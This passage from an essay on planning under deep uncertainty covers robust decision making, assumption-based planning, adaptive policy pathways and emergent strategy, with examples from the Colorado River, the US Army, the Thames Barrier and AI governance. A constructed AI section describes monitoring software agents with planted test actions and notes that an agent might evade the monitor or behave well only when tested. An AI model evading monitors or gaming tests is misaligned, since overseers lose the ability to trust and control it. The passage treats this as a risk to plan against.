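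The region went on to develop the measures that had the least regret. But Lake Powell and Lake Mead have since fallen to historically low levels, as Berggren wrote in *Creating a Sustainable Future for the Colorado River* for the conservation group Western Resource Advocates. The rules for storing and releasing water also need replacing after 2026, and The Colorado Sun (2025) reported in December that talks on the new ones had been stalled for months. These problems don't show that the analysis was wrong, since the team had warned of very dry futures. But the simulated manager started the next measure as soon as conditions required it, while in reality seven states, the federal government and the tribes have to agree on who will take less water.

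### Which futures and plans to include

Robust decision making can find failures only in the futures that analysts include. If the advisers in the invented example had divided sudden harm into two futures, one in which the stop works and one in which it fails, the plan with a stop would have had a largest regret of 45 and lost to the end-state plan, even though none of their scores had changed.

The same concern applies to the Colorado study on a much larger scale. Its more than 23,000 futures combined four types of water supply with six scenarios for demand, but they could still omit an important one if they all vary the same few assumptions. A workshop summary from the University of Arizona notes that earlier scenario planning in the basin did not explicitly focus on extreme climate, social and policy conditions occurring together. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term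 Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) cites the unexpected severity and length of the drought as evidence that the basin faces deep uncertainty.

The choice of plans to compare also affects their ranking, because regret is measured against the best plan available. Suppose that an adviser adds a fourth plan to the invented example, with no limits on AI, and scores it 95 if progress is slow, 20 if it is fast and 0 if harm is sudden. Its largest regret is 75. It raises the best score for slow progress from 80 to 95, so the largest regret of the end-state plan rises from 40 to 55, while that of the ordinary adaptive plan stays at 45. The ordinary adaptive plan now ranks above the end-state plan, solely because the adviser added a plan that nobody else would choose. The adaptive plan with a stop still ranks first, with a largest regret of 23.

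Defenders of the method can reply that its last step lets any participant propose new futures and plans, and that a planner who uses one best estimate leaves out far more. This is a good reply when the participants have varied experience and want to find the plan's weaknesses. It is less convincing when they share the same blind spot, as they may well do with a technology as new as advanced AI. The reply also doesn't help with far-fetched futures. If any participant can add one, someone can defeat almost any plan by inventing a future in which it fails, so the group has to decide which futures are plausible. That brings back some of the judgement about likelihood that the method was supposed to postpone.

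### Measures that disagree

Regret is only one measure of robustness. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) compared 11 of them in *Robustness Metrics* and broke each down into three choices. The analyst chooses whether to use raw scores, regrets or a pass or fail, then which futures to count, from the worst one alone to all of them, and finally how to combine the results, for example by averaging them or measuring how much they vary.

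These choices can change the ranking of the plans in the invented example. The plan with a stop comes first if the advisers compare worst scores, average scores or largest regrets. If they compare best scores, as an optimist might, the ordinary adaptive plan comes first with 80. If they count the futures in which a plan reaches a pass mark of 50, the plan with a stop passes in all three and the others pass in two each. With a pass mark of 60, all three plans tie, passing in two futures each.

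McPhail and colleagues tested the measures on 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply, 19 ways to operate Lake Como in Italy, and 11 plans for flood protection on the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine delta. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both ranked two plans in the same order.

| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Lake Como: flooding | Lake Como: irrigation | Waas: flood damage | Waas: deaths |
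|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Average score and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst score and best score | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

Worst score and largest regret had low agreement in Adelaide because many of the plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future, and ranking by worst score alone treats all of those plans as equal. The disagreement was greatest for a measure of how "peaked" the scores are, which agreed with the average on only 9 per cent of the Adelaide pairs. That isn't surprising, since a planner can learn little from the shape of a distribution about whether the results are good. The problem looks fairly small in these cases for planners who choose between average score and largest regret, the two most familiar measures here.

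The choice of robustness measure can still matter for adaptive plans. In *How robust is a robust policy?* (2016), Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt used five measures to design policies for Europe's transition to sustainable energy, and found that each emphasised a different aspect of robustness. They point out that the measure also affects when and how an adaptive policy should change. Two governments watching the same signposts could therefore set different triggers if they measured robustness differently.

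McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the decision. If a city must not run out of water, a minimum standard makes sense, and the more serious a failure would be, the more weight planners should give to bad futures. Regret is useful when people also worry about spending too much on protection they turn out not to need. By this guidance, people who think AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe should concentrate on the worst futures. But people who expect great benefits from AI would regard a needless delay as a serious loss, and would have reason to prefer regret or the average. The choice of measure is therefore partly a dispute about values. Analysts can make that dispute visible by showing the ranking under several measures, but they can't settle it.

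### The need for a model

The Colorado team could run 23,508 futures because the bureau had a trusted model of the river. Engineers know how much water a reservoir holds and how its operating rules work. The scores in the invented example had no such basis. If advisers make up the scores, a computer can still search thousands of combinations of their guesses, and the result may look more scientific than it is.

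Analysts don't always need a detailed model. Molina-Perez (2016) applied robust decision making to international climate policy with a fairly simple model of how clean energy technologies improve in advanced economies and spread to emerging ones. He combined 12 climate projections with 300 sets of assumptions about technology, and compared seven policies across the resulting 3,600 futures. No policy was robust in all of them. For most groups of futures in which clean technology was hard to transfer to emerging economies, no policy met the climate targets at an acceptable cost. A government could conclude that technology transfer deserves more attention, even if it didn't trust the model's exact temperatures. That conclusion depends on the model being right about the main forces that drive innovation.

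Researchers could build similar models of AI development. They could also treat the choice of model as one of the uncertain factors by testing the same plans in one model where AI speeds up AI research and another where progress stalls for lack of energy or data. Doing well in both would be stronger evidence that a plan is robust than doing well in only one.

Other people's responses to the plan would be harder to model. A rival state may speed up its AI programme when it sees another country build the means to stop its own, whereas a river doesn't change its flow because a government has adopted a new strategy. The plan's simulated score would therefore depend on a guess about the rival's behaviour, and analysts would have little past evidence to check it against.

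## Assumption-based planning

Planners who have no trusted model of the future can still examine the assumptions in their own plan. RAND developed assumption-based planning for this purpose, in work for the US Army that began in 1987 (Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*). The Army wanted to know how it should fight up to 30 years ahead. Its planners had been extending current trends to describe the most likely future and planning for that. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, consider this a good approach when the most likely future has, say, at least a 50 per cent chance of arriving. For most of the Cold War, planners were reasonably sure that the Soviet Union would still be the main threat in 10 or 20 years. After it collapsed, even the short term was very uncertain.

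The RAND team began with the assumptions in an existing plan, because planners can identify them. Planners who rely on trends instead begin with the outside world and then ask how it will affect their organisation.

### The five steps

The method has five steps:

1. List the plan's assumptions, including those nobody wrote down.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
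3. Choose signposts that would show that one of these assumptions is weakening.
4. Design shaping actions, which make an assumption likelier to hold.
5. Design hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

An assumption is load-bearing if planners would have to change the plan significantly if it proved false. The 1993 report calls such assumptions "important"; Dewar introduced the term "load-bearing" in his 2002 book, *Assumption-Based Planning*. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations and spent a great deal preparing to do so, but this assumption was not load-bearing because the Army would have operated in the same way alone. Its assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing because its way of fighting depended on them.

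An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers. Planners have to set that period first, since every assumption is vulnerable given enough time. They then consider plausible events, including unlikely ones.

Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for statements that reflect a real choice. For example, an army that prefers attack to defence probably believes something about its future enemies that makes attack the better option. A promise to have the best possible soldiers reveals little, because no army would promise otherwise.

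Dewar illustrates the last three steps with a dinner on a restaurant patio. The weather forecast is a signpost. Booking ahead is a shaping action, because it makes a table more likely to be free. Asking in advance to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedge against a breakdown.

Organisations rarely have the resources to take every action at once. According to Dewar and colleagues, planners can delay an action if they will get a warning that the relevant assumption is failing, early enough for the action to work. They can also wait if no warning is likely but the action would work quickly after the failure. Otherwise they should consider acting now. For example, if an assumption should hold for at least 25 years and a hedge against its failure takes eight years to prepare, the planners can wait 17 years before starting on the hedge. If the assumption is safe for only 20 years and the hedge takes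 20, they have to start today.

### An Army example

The RAND team tried the method on AirLand Battle-Future, a draft concept for how the Army would fight in the future. They read the documents, interviewed the people who wrote them, and agreed with the writers on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of which the documents had never stated.

To find the vulnerable assumptions, the team asked 16 people at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking up after sleeping for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing the Army's new role. The participants then read one another's questions and revised their own. The questions showed which changes they thought would matter. The team looked for changes that would break an assumption on the list, and chose four pairs of change and assumption for a three-day workshop. Its participants explored four futures,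 each with one failed assumption.

In one of these futures, other countries had learned to defeat America's long-range weapons. There were fairly clear signposts for this, such as demonstrations of technology that could counter precision guidance or stealth. The main shaping action was research to keep the weapons effective. But an enemy might reveal a countermeasure only in battle, as happened with anti-tank weapons in the Arab-Israeli War of 1973, so Dewar and colleagues concluded that some hedging could not wait for a signpost.

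In another future, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's main peacekeeper, and the Army worked mostly at home. The participants could not name any one event that would clearly show that this future was arriving, since even several UN missions in a row might mean little. They sketched a response anyway, with a small combat force, a large reserve for domestic work, and regular soldiers to train the reserve. They also decided they preferred this future to the present, and looked for shaping actions to bring it about.

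Dewar reports one direct effect on policy. In 1987 RAND pointed out that proposed doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that America would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the Army revised the doctrine to address how much the lead mattered. The assumption later became more secure, so the case is evidence that the method helped planners notice a risk, but not that it saved them from a failure.

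### Testing an end-state plan

In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar writes that the method is not useful for planning from scratch. The method deliberately leaves out the future in which every assumption holds, the one most plans are written for. Planners who have chosen an end state for AI can therefore keep it and use the method to test their plan for reaching it.

For a moratorium on advanced AI, planners could start with its reliance on visible stocks of chips. A signpost would be a research team matching a banned system's abilities with a tenth of the computing power. Governments could shape the outcome by restricting the publication of more efficient training methods. They could hedge by setting up inspections that don't depend on counting chips, such as protected channels for employees to report secret projects. These steps all serve the original goal, but the exercise may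 lead planners to change it. Participants in the Army workshop who imagined a failed assumption in detail ended up wanting something different.

The plan also has to be specific enough to test. Dewar and colleagues once applied the method to an Army list of every modernisation project worth considering with an unlimited budget. The list covered almost anything that could happen, so its assumptions were too general to be useful until officials fitted it to a budget. RAND had a related problem with Force XXI, the Army's plan for the twenty-first century. The plan was incomplete, so Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) had to add a step to try to connect its assumptions with its recommended actions. A vision in which AI is safe and everyone benefits is similar to the unlimited list, and planners would have far more to examine in a moratorium with a threshold and inspectors.

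### Assumptions behind proposals to govern AI

In *AI Governance at the Frontier* (November 2025), Narayanan, Ji and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology listed the assumptions behind five American proposals for governing the most capable AI. The proposals were OpenAI's account of its own safety practices, a framework from three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, the Californian bill SB 1047, and a framework from four US senators. For each proposal, the researchers asked why to govern, what to govern, who should do it and how, and then worked out what had to be true for the answers to fit together.

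All five proposals depend on safety or risk management standards and on developers, users and governments sharing information. Four depend on governments having enough technical talent, and four on independent auditors having the capacity and access to examine AI systems. The proposals overlap much less in their techniques. For example, only two or three rely on preventing model theft or on monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that policymakers can act before choosing between proposals by investing in the conditions that several of them depend on.

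This is close to a robust strategy, but it looks for what helps across proposals instead of across futures. The advice is sensible for information sharing, which would be useful under almost any policy. But a shared assumption can still be false, and the proposals that share it would fail together. Narayanan and colleagues cite research on obstacles to good auditing, including auditors who lack independence. They also warn that their five proposals do not represent every view, and that a proposal may not mention an assumption its authors would accept.

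Narayanan and colleagues identify the assumptions but do not judge the proposals. SB 1047 is a good candidate for the remaining steps because its requirements were specific. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power to adopt safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down completely. Developers would have been liable if they failed to take proper care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and California later passed a less comprehensive law.

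The assumptions in the first column below come from Narayanan and colleagues. The other three columns are illustrations.

| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors have the skill and access to check developers | A year before audits are due, there are too few qualified auditors | Fund training and agree on standards for audits | Keep a small state team that can test the riskiest models |
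| Computing power is a good guide to a model's danger | A model below the limit matches larger ones on tests of dangerous abilities | Revise the limit every year as training methods change | Give officials the power to cover any model that fails a safety test |
| Developers can shut a model down completely | A developer fails a shutdown drill or reports a stolen model | Require regular drills and better security | Prepare emergency plans for a model that nobody can recall |
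| The state has enough technical staff | The responsible agency can't fill its specialist posts | Raise pay and borrow experts from universities | Arrange for outside auditors to do some of the work |

The actions differ in urgency. The state would need to prepare emergency plans at once, because a thief may copy a model without any warning and the plans take time to write. It would probably see a shortage of auditors coming, but too late to train more, since training takes years. If officials already had the authority to extend the limit on computing power to smaller models, they could wait for test results before using it.

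The hedges can also interfere with the shaping actions. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, when standing your ground may prevent an attack but backing away to get a head start may invite one. If the state built a large testing team of its own, private firms might see less reason to train auditors, and the shortage would become more likely.

### Assumptions that fail unnoticed or together

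Dewar and colleagues admit that planners can never know when their list of assumptions is complete. But they argue that the list grows each time an organisation repeats the exercise, and that missing an assumption in one round matters less than neglecting the serious ones already listed. Dewar adds that a written list helps outsiders spot what is missing, especially if the planners present it with the words "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of."

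He gives an example from late 2000, when RAND's analysts told a manufacturer's head of planning that his plans seemed to assume endless economic growth. The planner was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. Although the analysts had found the assumption, the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. Repeating the exercise also helps little if the first failure is irreversible, as some of the failures AI strategists fear would be.

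Planners may also notice a possibility but fail to take it seriously. Dewar opens his book with a group of American officers in 1940 who dismiss the suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii. According to Dewar and colleagues, Swiss watchmakers built the first digital watch but thought it had little to do with their business.

Assumptions can also fail together. Dewar and colleagues recommend examining each failure alone, except where a combination clearly has special effects, because *M* possible failures can combine in 2ᴹ − 1 ways. With 23 failures, that is more than eight million combinations. SB 1047 seems to contain one of the exceptions. Auditing firms and the state agency would recruit from the same small group of specialists, so a shortage would probably hit both. Yet the hedge for too few auditors is a team of state experts, and the hedge for too few state experts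 is to use auditors. Each hedge looks sound when its failure is examined alone, but neither works if both groups are short of people. Narayanan and colleagues also discuss how assumptions depend on one another, but leave the full analysis to others.

### How much to hedge

An organisation can imagine far more failures than it can afford to prepare for. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a defence policy group, argued that this gave the Pentagon a reason to keep spending. In its account, planners shifted their attention from the Soviet threat to "uncertainty", beginning with work at RAND in the late 1980s, and used uncertainty to justify a military budget only 23 per cent below the 1976 to 1990 average. The group was criticising a whole family of planning methods, but assumption-based planning is open to the same charge. Its inventors deliberately made it risk-averse because they thought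 the armed forces could not take the risks a business can.

Dewar and colleagues offer a rough guide for planners who have too many failures to consider. Planners can rank the failures by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its chance of failing, and begin with the responses that cost least relative to the risk. Leaders then decide which responses to fund. But this ranking requires probabilities, which people facing deep uncertainty lack. Dewar and colleagues note that planners might well have dropped the disappearance of the threat in Europe from their list as too unlikely, yet it happened.

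As with the Colorado River, planners can instead ask how likely a failure must be for a hedge to pay for itself. If a hedge costs $10 million a year and would prevent $500 million of damage, it is worth buying when the annual chance of the damage is above 2 per cent. The calculation is much less useful for mass deaths or a permanent loss of control, because people disagree widely about how to value those outcomes.

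RAND has also built on the method, which Aaron, Trujillo and colleagues (2008) describe in *Comparing Alternative United States Counterterrorism Strategies* as the foundation for a family of quantitative methods for deep uncertainty. Planners with a usable model can simulate their hedges in many futures and compare the regrets, but those without one still have to rely on judgement.

### Planners who protect their plan

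The people who know a plan best often wrote it, and they have reasons to leave some assumptions unexamined. Dewar and colleagues call these assumptions "suppressed". Their example is the Army's concept, which assumed there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. They take no position on whether an organisation should discuss such assumptions openly, but recommend reviewing them occasionally, in private if necessary. A private review is a weak safeguard if the reviewers have the most to lose.

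According to the foreword to a study by Fitzsimmons, uncertainty, complexity and bureaucracy combine to undermine the Pentagon's scenario planning. Chatham House, a British policy institute, observes that the assumptions in AI policy are rarely neutral and tend to serve particular groups.

Defenders of the method reply that politics affects every plan, and that a list of assumptions at least makes it easier to see where. Dewar and colleagues think the list also gives dissenters a legitimate way to make their case. They point to the 1920s, when the Army's bureaucracy discouraged the study of tank warfare and only the political skill of a few officers kept it going.

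Outsiders can also examine a plan's assumptions themselves. In 2001 Echevarria criticised the assumptions behind a military concept called Rapid Decisive Operations. One was that a single quick operation could combine every kind of national power, but he pointed out that blockades and sanctions usually take a long time to work. He recommended adapting RAND's method to examine new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues also examined other people's proposals.

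An AI company's safety plan may rest on the assumption that the company should keep building more capable models. Outside analysts could list this assumption more easily than the company's employees could. The company would still have to give the analysts enough access to understand the plan, and its leaders would have to pay for hedges against the assumption being wrong.

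## Adaptive policy pathways

Assumption-based planning needs an existing plan. Planners who are writing a new one and expect to revise it for decades can use dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, 2013) built this method from two older approaches and tried it on water management in the Rhine delta.

### The two approaches behind it

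Dynamic adaptive planning, which Haasnoot and colleagues call by its earlier name, adaptive policymaking, grew out of assumption-based planning. Planners state their objectives, draw up a basic plan and strengthen it before they carry it out. They strengthen it with shaping and hedging actions, mitigating actions that reduce harm the plan will probably cause, and seizing actions that take advantage of likely opportunities. Soundproofing the houses under a new runway's flight path would be a mitigating action.

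The planners also choose signposts, give each one a trigger, and agree on how to respond if it is reached. They might defend the plan without altering it, correct part of it, or expand it to exploit a success. They reassess the whole plan if its main assumptions have clearly failed. Haasnoot and colleagues found that this framework left practical questions open, such as how to find a plan's weak points, in what order to act, and when to hedge at once instead of waiting for a signpost.

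The other approach, adaptation pathways, came from water management. Its central idea is the adaptation tipping point, the condition under which an action stops meeting the objectives. A dike designed for half a metre of sea-level rise reaches its tipping point when the sea has risen by that much. The date when this happens is the dike's "sell-by date", which depends on how fast the sea rises. To get a range of dates for each action, analysts run a simple, fast computer model through many transient scenarios, which follow a possible future year by year instead of describing only how it ends. The dates only have to be roughly right, so it may be enough to know that a dike will last about 50 years, and at least 40.

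Analysts could use adaptation pathways to map how actions might follow one another, and dynamic adaptive planning gave them the procedure they lacked for turning that map into a plan.

### From objectives to a plan

Haasnoot and colleagues set out the combined method in eight steps:

1. Describe the system, the main uncertainties, and what would count as success, in terms that someone can measure.
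2. Compare that standard with the present and with a range of futures in which nobody adopts a new policy. Any gap calls for action.
3. List a wide range of possible actions.
4. Test each action in every scenario, estimate its sell-by date, and drop the ineffective ones.
5. Join the remaining actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one reaches its tipping point, and draw them on a map.
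6. Choose a few preferred pathways, perhaps two to four, that suit people with different priorities.
7. Choose signposts, triggers, and the actions that would keep each pathway on course.
8. Write the plan, stating what to do now, what to prepare now so that later actions stay possible, and what to monitor.

The planners then carry out the early actions, watch the signposts, and hold back the other actions until a trigger arrives.

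A tipping point is the value at which the present measure fails, while a trigger is the value at which people start work on the next one. The trigger therefore has to come earlier, by at least the lead time. If the underlying change is steady,

trigger = tipping point − (rate of change × lead time)

Haasnoot and colleagues compare the map to a metro map, on which several lines lead to the same station. The method is closer to end-state planning than this emphasis on flexibility suggests, because every route on the map meets the same minimum standard, and planners can't say an action has failed until they have agreed on that standard. If people later raise the standard, as Britain did with its carbon target, the sell-by dates move closer.

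### A small map

In an invented example, a coastal town expects the sea to rise by 1 centimetre a year. Its council can raise the dikes, which takes 10 years, or build a storm barrier across the river mouth, which takes 25.

| Defence in place | Tipping point | Transfer to | Lead time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dikes | 30 cm, in year 30 | Higher dikes | 10 years | 20 cm, in year 20 |
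| Higher dikes | 60 cm, in year 60 | Storm barrier | 25 years | 35 cm, in year 35 |

The map also has a shorter route, straight from the existing dikes to the barrier. It would save the cost of raising the dikes, but the council would have to decide on the barrier when the sea had risen only 5 centimetres. Both routes need the land at the river mouth. Reserving it now costs little, while letting a developer build houses there could rule out the barrier. If the sea rose twice as fast, it would already be too late for the shorter route, and the council would have to start on both the higher dikes and the barrier at 10 centimetres.

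In an example from Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners have four other actions to choose from. Two would meet the targets for the rest of the century in every scenario. A third would last only about five years, so planners would soon have to pay for another change. The fourth would last the century unless one particular scenario came true. A scorecard beside the pathways map compares the costs and side effects of the nine resulting routes.

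### The Thames Estuary

Before the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, authorities managed London's flood risk by raising the defences after catastrophic floods, according to the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England. The agency and its partners published the plan, which looks ahead to the end of the century, in 2012. The best-known defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates near Woolwich that has been in use since 1982, according to the engineering institution IET. Walls and embankments upstream hold back ordinary high tides, and the Environment Agency closes the barrier when it forecasts a tide that would overtop them.

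In the current version of the plan, the Environment Agency and its partners maintain the defences and plan upgrades until 2035, raise the defences between 2035 and 2050, and upgrade or replace the barrier by 2070. The choice between upgrading and replacing it depends partly on how far the sea rises. According to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021), the rise could reach 1.15 metres by 2100. The agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten.

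The first full review led to an update in 2023, which changed two of the four main dates:

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide on the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option in place | 2070 | 2070 |

The Environment Agency also confirmed that all the options for the barrier should stay open until the decision. Published accounts agree that the date for the upstream defences moved from 2065 to 2050, but they give different reasons. In a press release, the agency cited accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan expected, and that the date moved because the agency was closing the barrier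 more often.

The two explanations are compatible, since a higher sea means more closures, but the sea is not the only cause. The barrier was built to keep tides out, and the Environment Agency now also uses it to reduce river flooding upstream. The agency wants to average no more than 50 closures a year, and plans to change how it operates the barrier in 2035 so that the barrier lasts until 2070. Higher upstream walls would also help, because fewer tides would overtop them.

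Even the rate of sea level rise is hard to determine. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the five-year review, found a rise of about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly above the plan's projection, although the average over the previous 70 years was below that projection. The ten-year review used 1990 to 2018 and found 3.6 millimetres a year, as the University of Southampton reported. The agency can tolerate this disagreement because the two recent rates would produce a rise of about 14 or 11 centimetres over 30 years, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about the rest of the century.

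The preparatory work is slow. The Environment Agency expected to clarify the legal responsibilities of the defences' owners by 2025 and, by 2030, to agree on a plan for raising the defences. That leaves 20 years to finish the upstream works. The agency also had consultants study lead times for the downstream works during the ten-year review, according to JBA Consulting's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan*.

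In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that even the new dates might be too late. Senior agency officials told the newspaper that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because heavier use had worn it out faster than expected. Rosanes summarises the report in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*. The agency had closed the barrier more than 221 times since 1982, including 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, and expected 50 closures a year by 2035. A replacement could cost at least £20 billion, against earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion, and take up to 30 years to build.

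With a lead time of 30 years, a decision in 2040 would produce a new barrier in 2070, as planned. But if London needs one by 2060, the decision is due by 2030, and if it needs one by 2050, the decision was due in 2020. These figures come from officials' remarks to a newspaper, and the longest construction time may be too pessimistic. The agency replied publicly that it was "actively assessing" options for upgrading or replacing the barrier (Greenwich Wire, 2026).

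The Thames plan is good evidence that regular reviews can move a deadline while there is still time to act on it, but weaker evidence that the action will follow. Some officials doubt that the agency can raise the upstream defences as planned, because so many landowners would have to cooperate.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands adopted similar ideas after its government set up a commission in 2007 to advise on preventing flood disasters. The commission's advice led to a Delta Act and a Delta Programme to protect the country from floods and secure its fresh water. The programme's chair said in 2010 that it "seeks to maximize flexibility; keeping options open and avoiding 'lock-in'".

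Haasnoot and colleagues took as their test case one part of the programme's problem, the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies fresh water to much of the country in dry periods. They defined success as no floods for the next 100 years, water shortages no more often than the present one year in ten, and no harm to nature. In their scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the population either falls from 16 million to 12 million or grows to 24 million.

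They estimated that current management would meet the water objectives for about 30 years, and that improvements within the existing system would add about ten. Flood protection needs its own measures, since a higher sea makes it harder to drain the lake by gravity. The government could let the lake rise with the sea and raise the dikes around it, or keep the lake at its present level and install very large pumps. Planners who looked only at flooding could easily miss that choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store extra water for droughts.

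Haasnoot and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration. They based the sell-by dates on expert judgement and early model results, and assumed that climate and society would change at a steady rate.

### A constructed pathway for AI

The following hypothetical pathway illustrates how the method might work for AI. A company uses AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to maintain its software. Its objective is to catch at least 98 per cent of the agents' harmful actions before they do damage. To measure this, its security team regularly plants harmless imitations of such actions in the agents' work and counts how many go undetected.

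| Measure | Stops being enough when | Next measure | What to build early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review the agents' riskier actions | Staff miss more than 2 per cent of the planted actions | A separate AI monitor checks every action and holds suspicious ones for a person to decide | A complete record of the agents' actions, to train and test the monitor |
| AI monitor with human decisions | The monitor misses more than 2 per cent of the planted actions | Agents work only on an isolated network, and people take back the riskiest work | The isolated network, and enough engineers who can do the work without agents |

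Suppose the staff's miss rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month as the agents do more work, and the monitor takes six months to install. The company should then start installing it when the miss rate reaches 1.4 per cent. To tell 1.4 per cent from 2 per cent with reasonable confidence, the security team would have to plant roughly 2,000 actions. With only 100, it would expect one or two misses at either rate.

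The last item in the table is the easiest to lose. The company saves money every year by employing fewer engineers, but once they are gone it can no longer take the work back quickly. That would be the same kind of mistake as a council allowing houses on the land it had set aside for its barrier.

The transfer from staff to the monitor resembles the flood cases fairly well, since the workload grows gradually and the company can count the misses. The transfer to the isolated network resembles them less, because the company might install a new model that gets past the monitor far more often than the old one did, and the miss rate could then pass its trigger and its tipping point on the same day. An agent that could recognise the planted actions might also behave well only during the tests, whereas measuring the sea does not change how much it rises.

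### Which AI measures resemble flood defences

Adaptive policy pathways fit AI most closely where a measure's tipping point depends on physical construction. Suppose a country has enough inspectors to visit 20 large data centres a year. It will need more when the twenty-first opens. A developer needs land, permits and a grid connection long before that, so the government can see the date approaching and compare it with the time needed to train more inspectors. Planning the electricity supply for AI is similar. However, a developer could avoid inspection by spreading its work over many small sites.

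Adaptive pathways are a poor match for measures that depend on what a model can do. Abilities increase in steps, with each new model, and testers may underestimate a model until its users find better ways to use it. Officials therefore can't simply extend a trend through past readings, as the Thames analysts did with sea level. Measures that depend on a rival state's plans fit even less well, because the state may keep the most important signpost secret.

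The method's tolerance for rough dates also helps much less here. If a dike will last between 40 and 60 years and its replacement takes 15, nobody has to decide for at least 25 years. But planners might think that an AI safeguard could last anywhere from one year to 20, with a replacement that takes three years to build. Because the safeguard could fail before the replacement is ready, a cautious planner would start building at once instead of waiting for a trigger. If the safeguard then lasted 20 years, the replacement would be ready 17 years early. Whether starting at once is sensible or wasteful depends on how bad a failure would be. The map is still useful, mainly as a list of what takes longest to prepare and which early choices would rule out later ones.

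AI planners could also learn from the Thames to monitor their own measures as closely as the danger. The sea rose about as fast as the original plan expected, but the agency was using the barrier more, partly for a job it was not built to do. Similarly, if ministers asked a government team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities to also check software for schools and hospitals, the team could fall behind on the dangerous models even if those models improved no faster than expected.

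People in London also agree on a minimum standard, which is that the city should stay dry. Haasnoot and colleagues allow for disagreement by drawing preferred pathways for people with different priorities. This works when people disagree about cost or side effects, but less well when they can't agree on the minimum standard. Someone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and someone who wants to build it soon would disagree about whether almost any AI safeguard had reached its tipping point. They could share a list of signposts but would need separate pathway maps.

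## Emergent strategy

Planners who use adaptive pathways still lay out their possible courses of action in advance. Supporters of emergent strategy act without such a plan, and can often describe their strategy only afterwards. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg did most to develop the idea, and OpenAI has defended something close to it as the way to make AI safe.

### Intended and realised strategy

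Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, treated strategy as a pattern in what an organisation does, whether or not anyone planned it. They used five terms:

- Intended strategy is what the leaders plan.
- Realised strategy is the pattern in what the organisation actually does.
- Deliberate strategy is the part of the plan that the organisation carries out.
- Unrealised strategy is the part that it drops or fails to achieve.
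- Emergent strategy is the part of the realised pattern that nobody intended.

Suppose a government plans to license AI developers and fund safety research. It funds the research, but the licensing bill fails. Ministries keep asking the government's testing unit for help when they buy AI systems, and after three years the unit is advising the whole government on purchases. The research is deliberate strategy, the licensing is unrealised strategy, and the advice on purchases is emergent strategy.

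A perfectly deliberate strategy would need precise intentions, shared by nearly everyone in the organisation, and no outside interference. A perfectly emergent one would need consistent action without any intention. Both are rare, so Mintzberg and Waters described eight types that run roughly from the most deliberate to the most emergent. The illustrations below are invented.

| Type | Where the pattern comes from | Illustration |
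|---|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders write detailed plans and enforce them | A ministry builds five data centres on a fixed schedule |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader has a personal vision, which she can revise | A founder steers her laboratory towards robotics |
| Ideological | Members share beliefs and hold one another to them | Researchers turn down weapons work without an order |
| Umbrella | Leaders set limits or broad targets, and others act within them | A company bans some uses of its model and lets teams choose the products |
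| Process | Leaders control hiring and procedures, and leave the content to others | A funder picks good researchers, who choose their own topics |
| Unconnected | One part of the organisation goes its own way | A small team builds tools that head office never requested |
| Consensus | People adjust to one another until they converge | Several teams adopt the same safety test because each finds it useful |
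| Imposed | Outsiders dictate or narrow the choices | A chip shortage forces a laboratory to train smaller models |

### Muddling through

The political scientist Charles Lindblom had already made a similar argument about government in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). He imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. Using what he called the "root" method, she would rank all the relevant values, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy against them. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complex problem, because people lack the information and disagree about the ranking.

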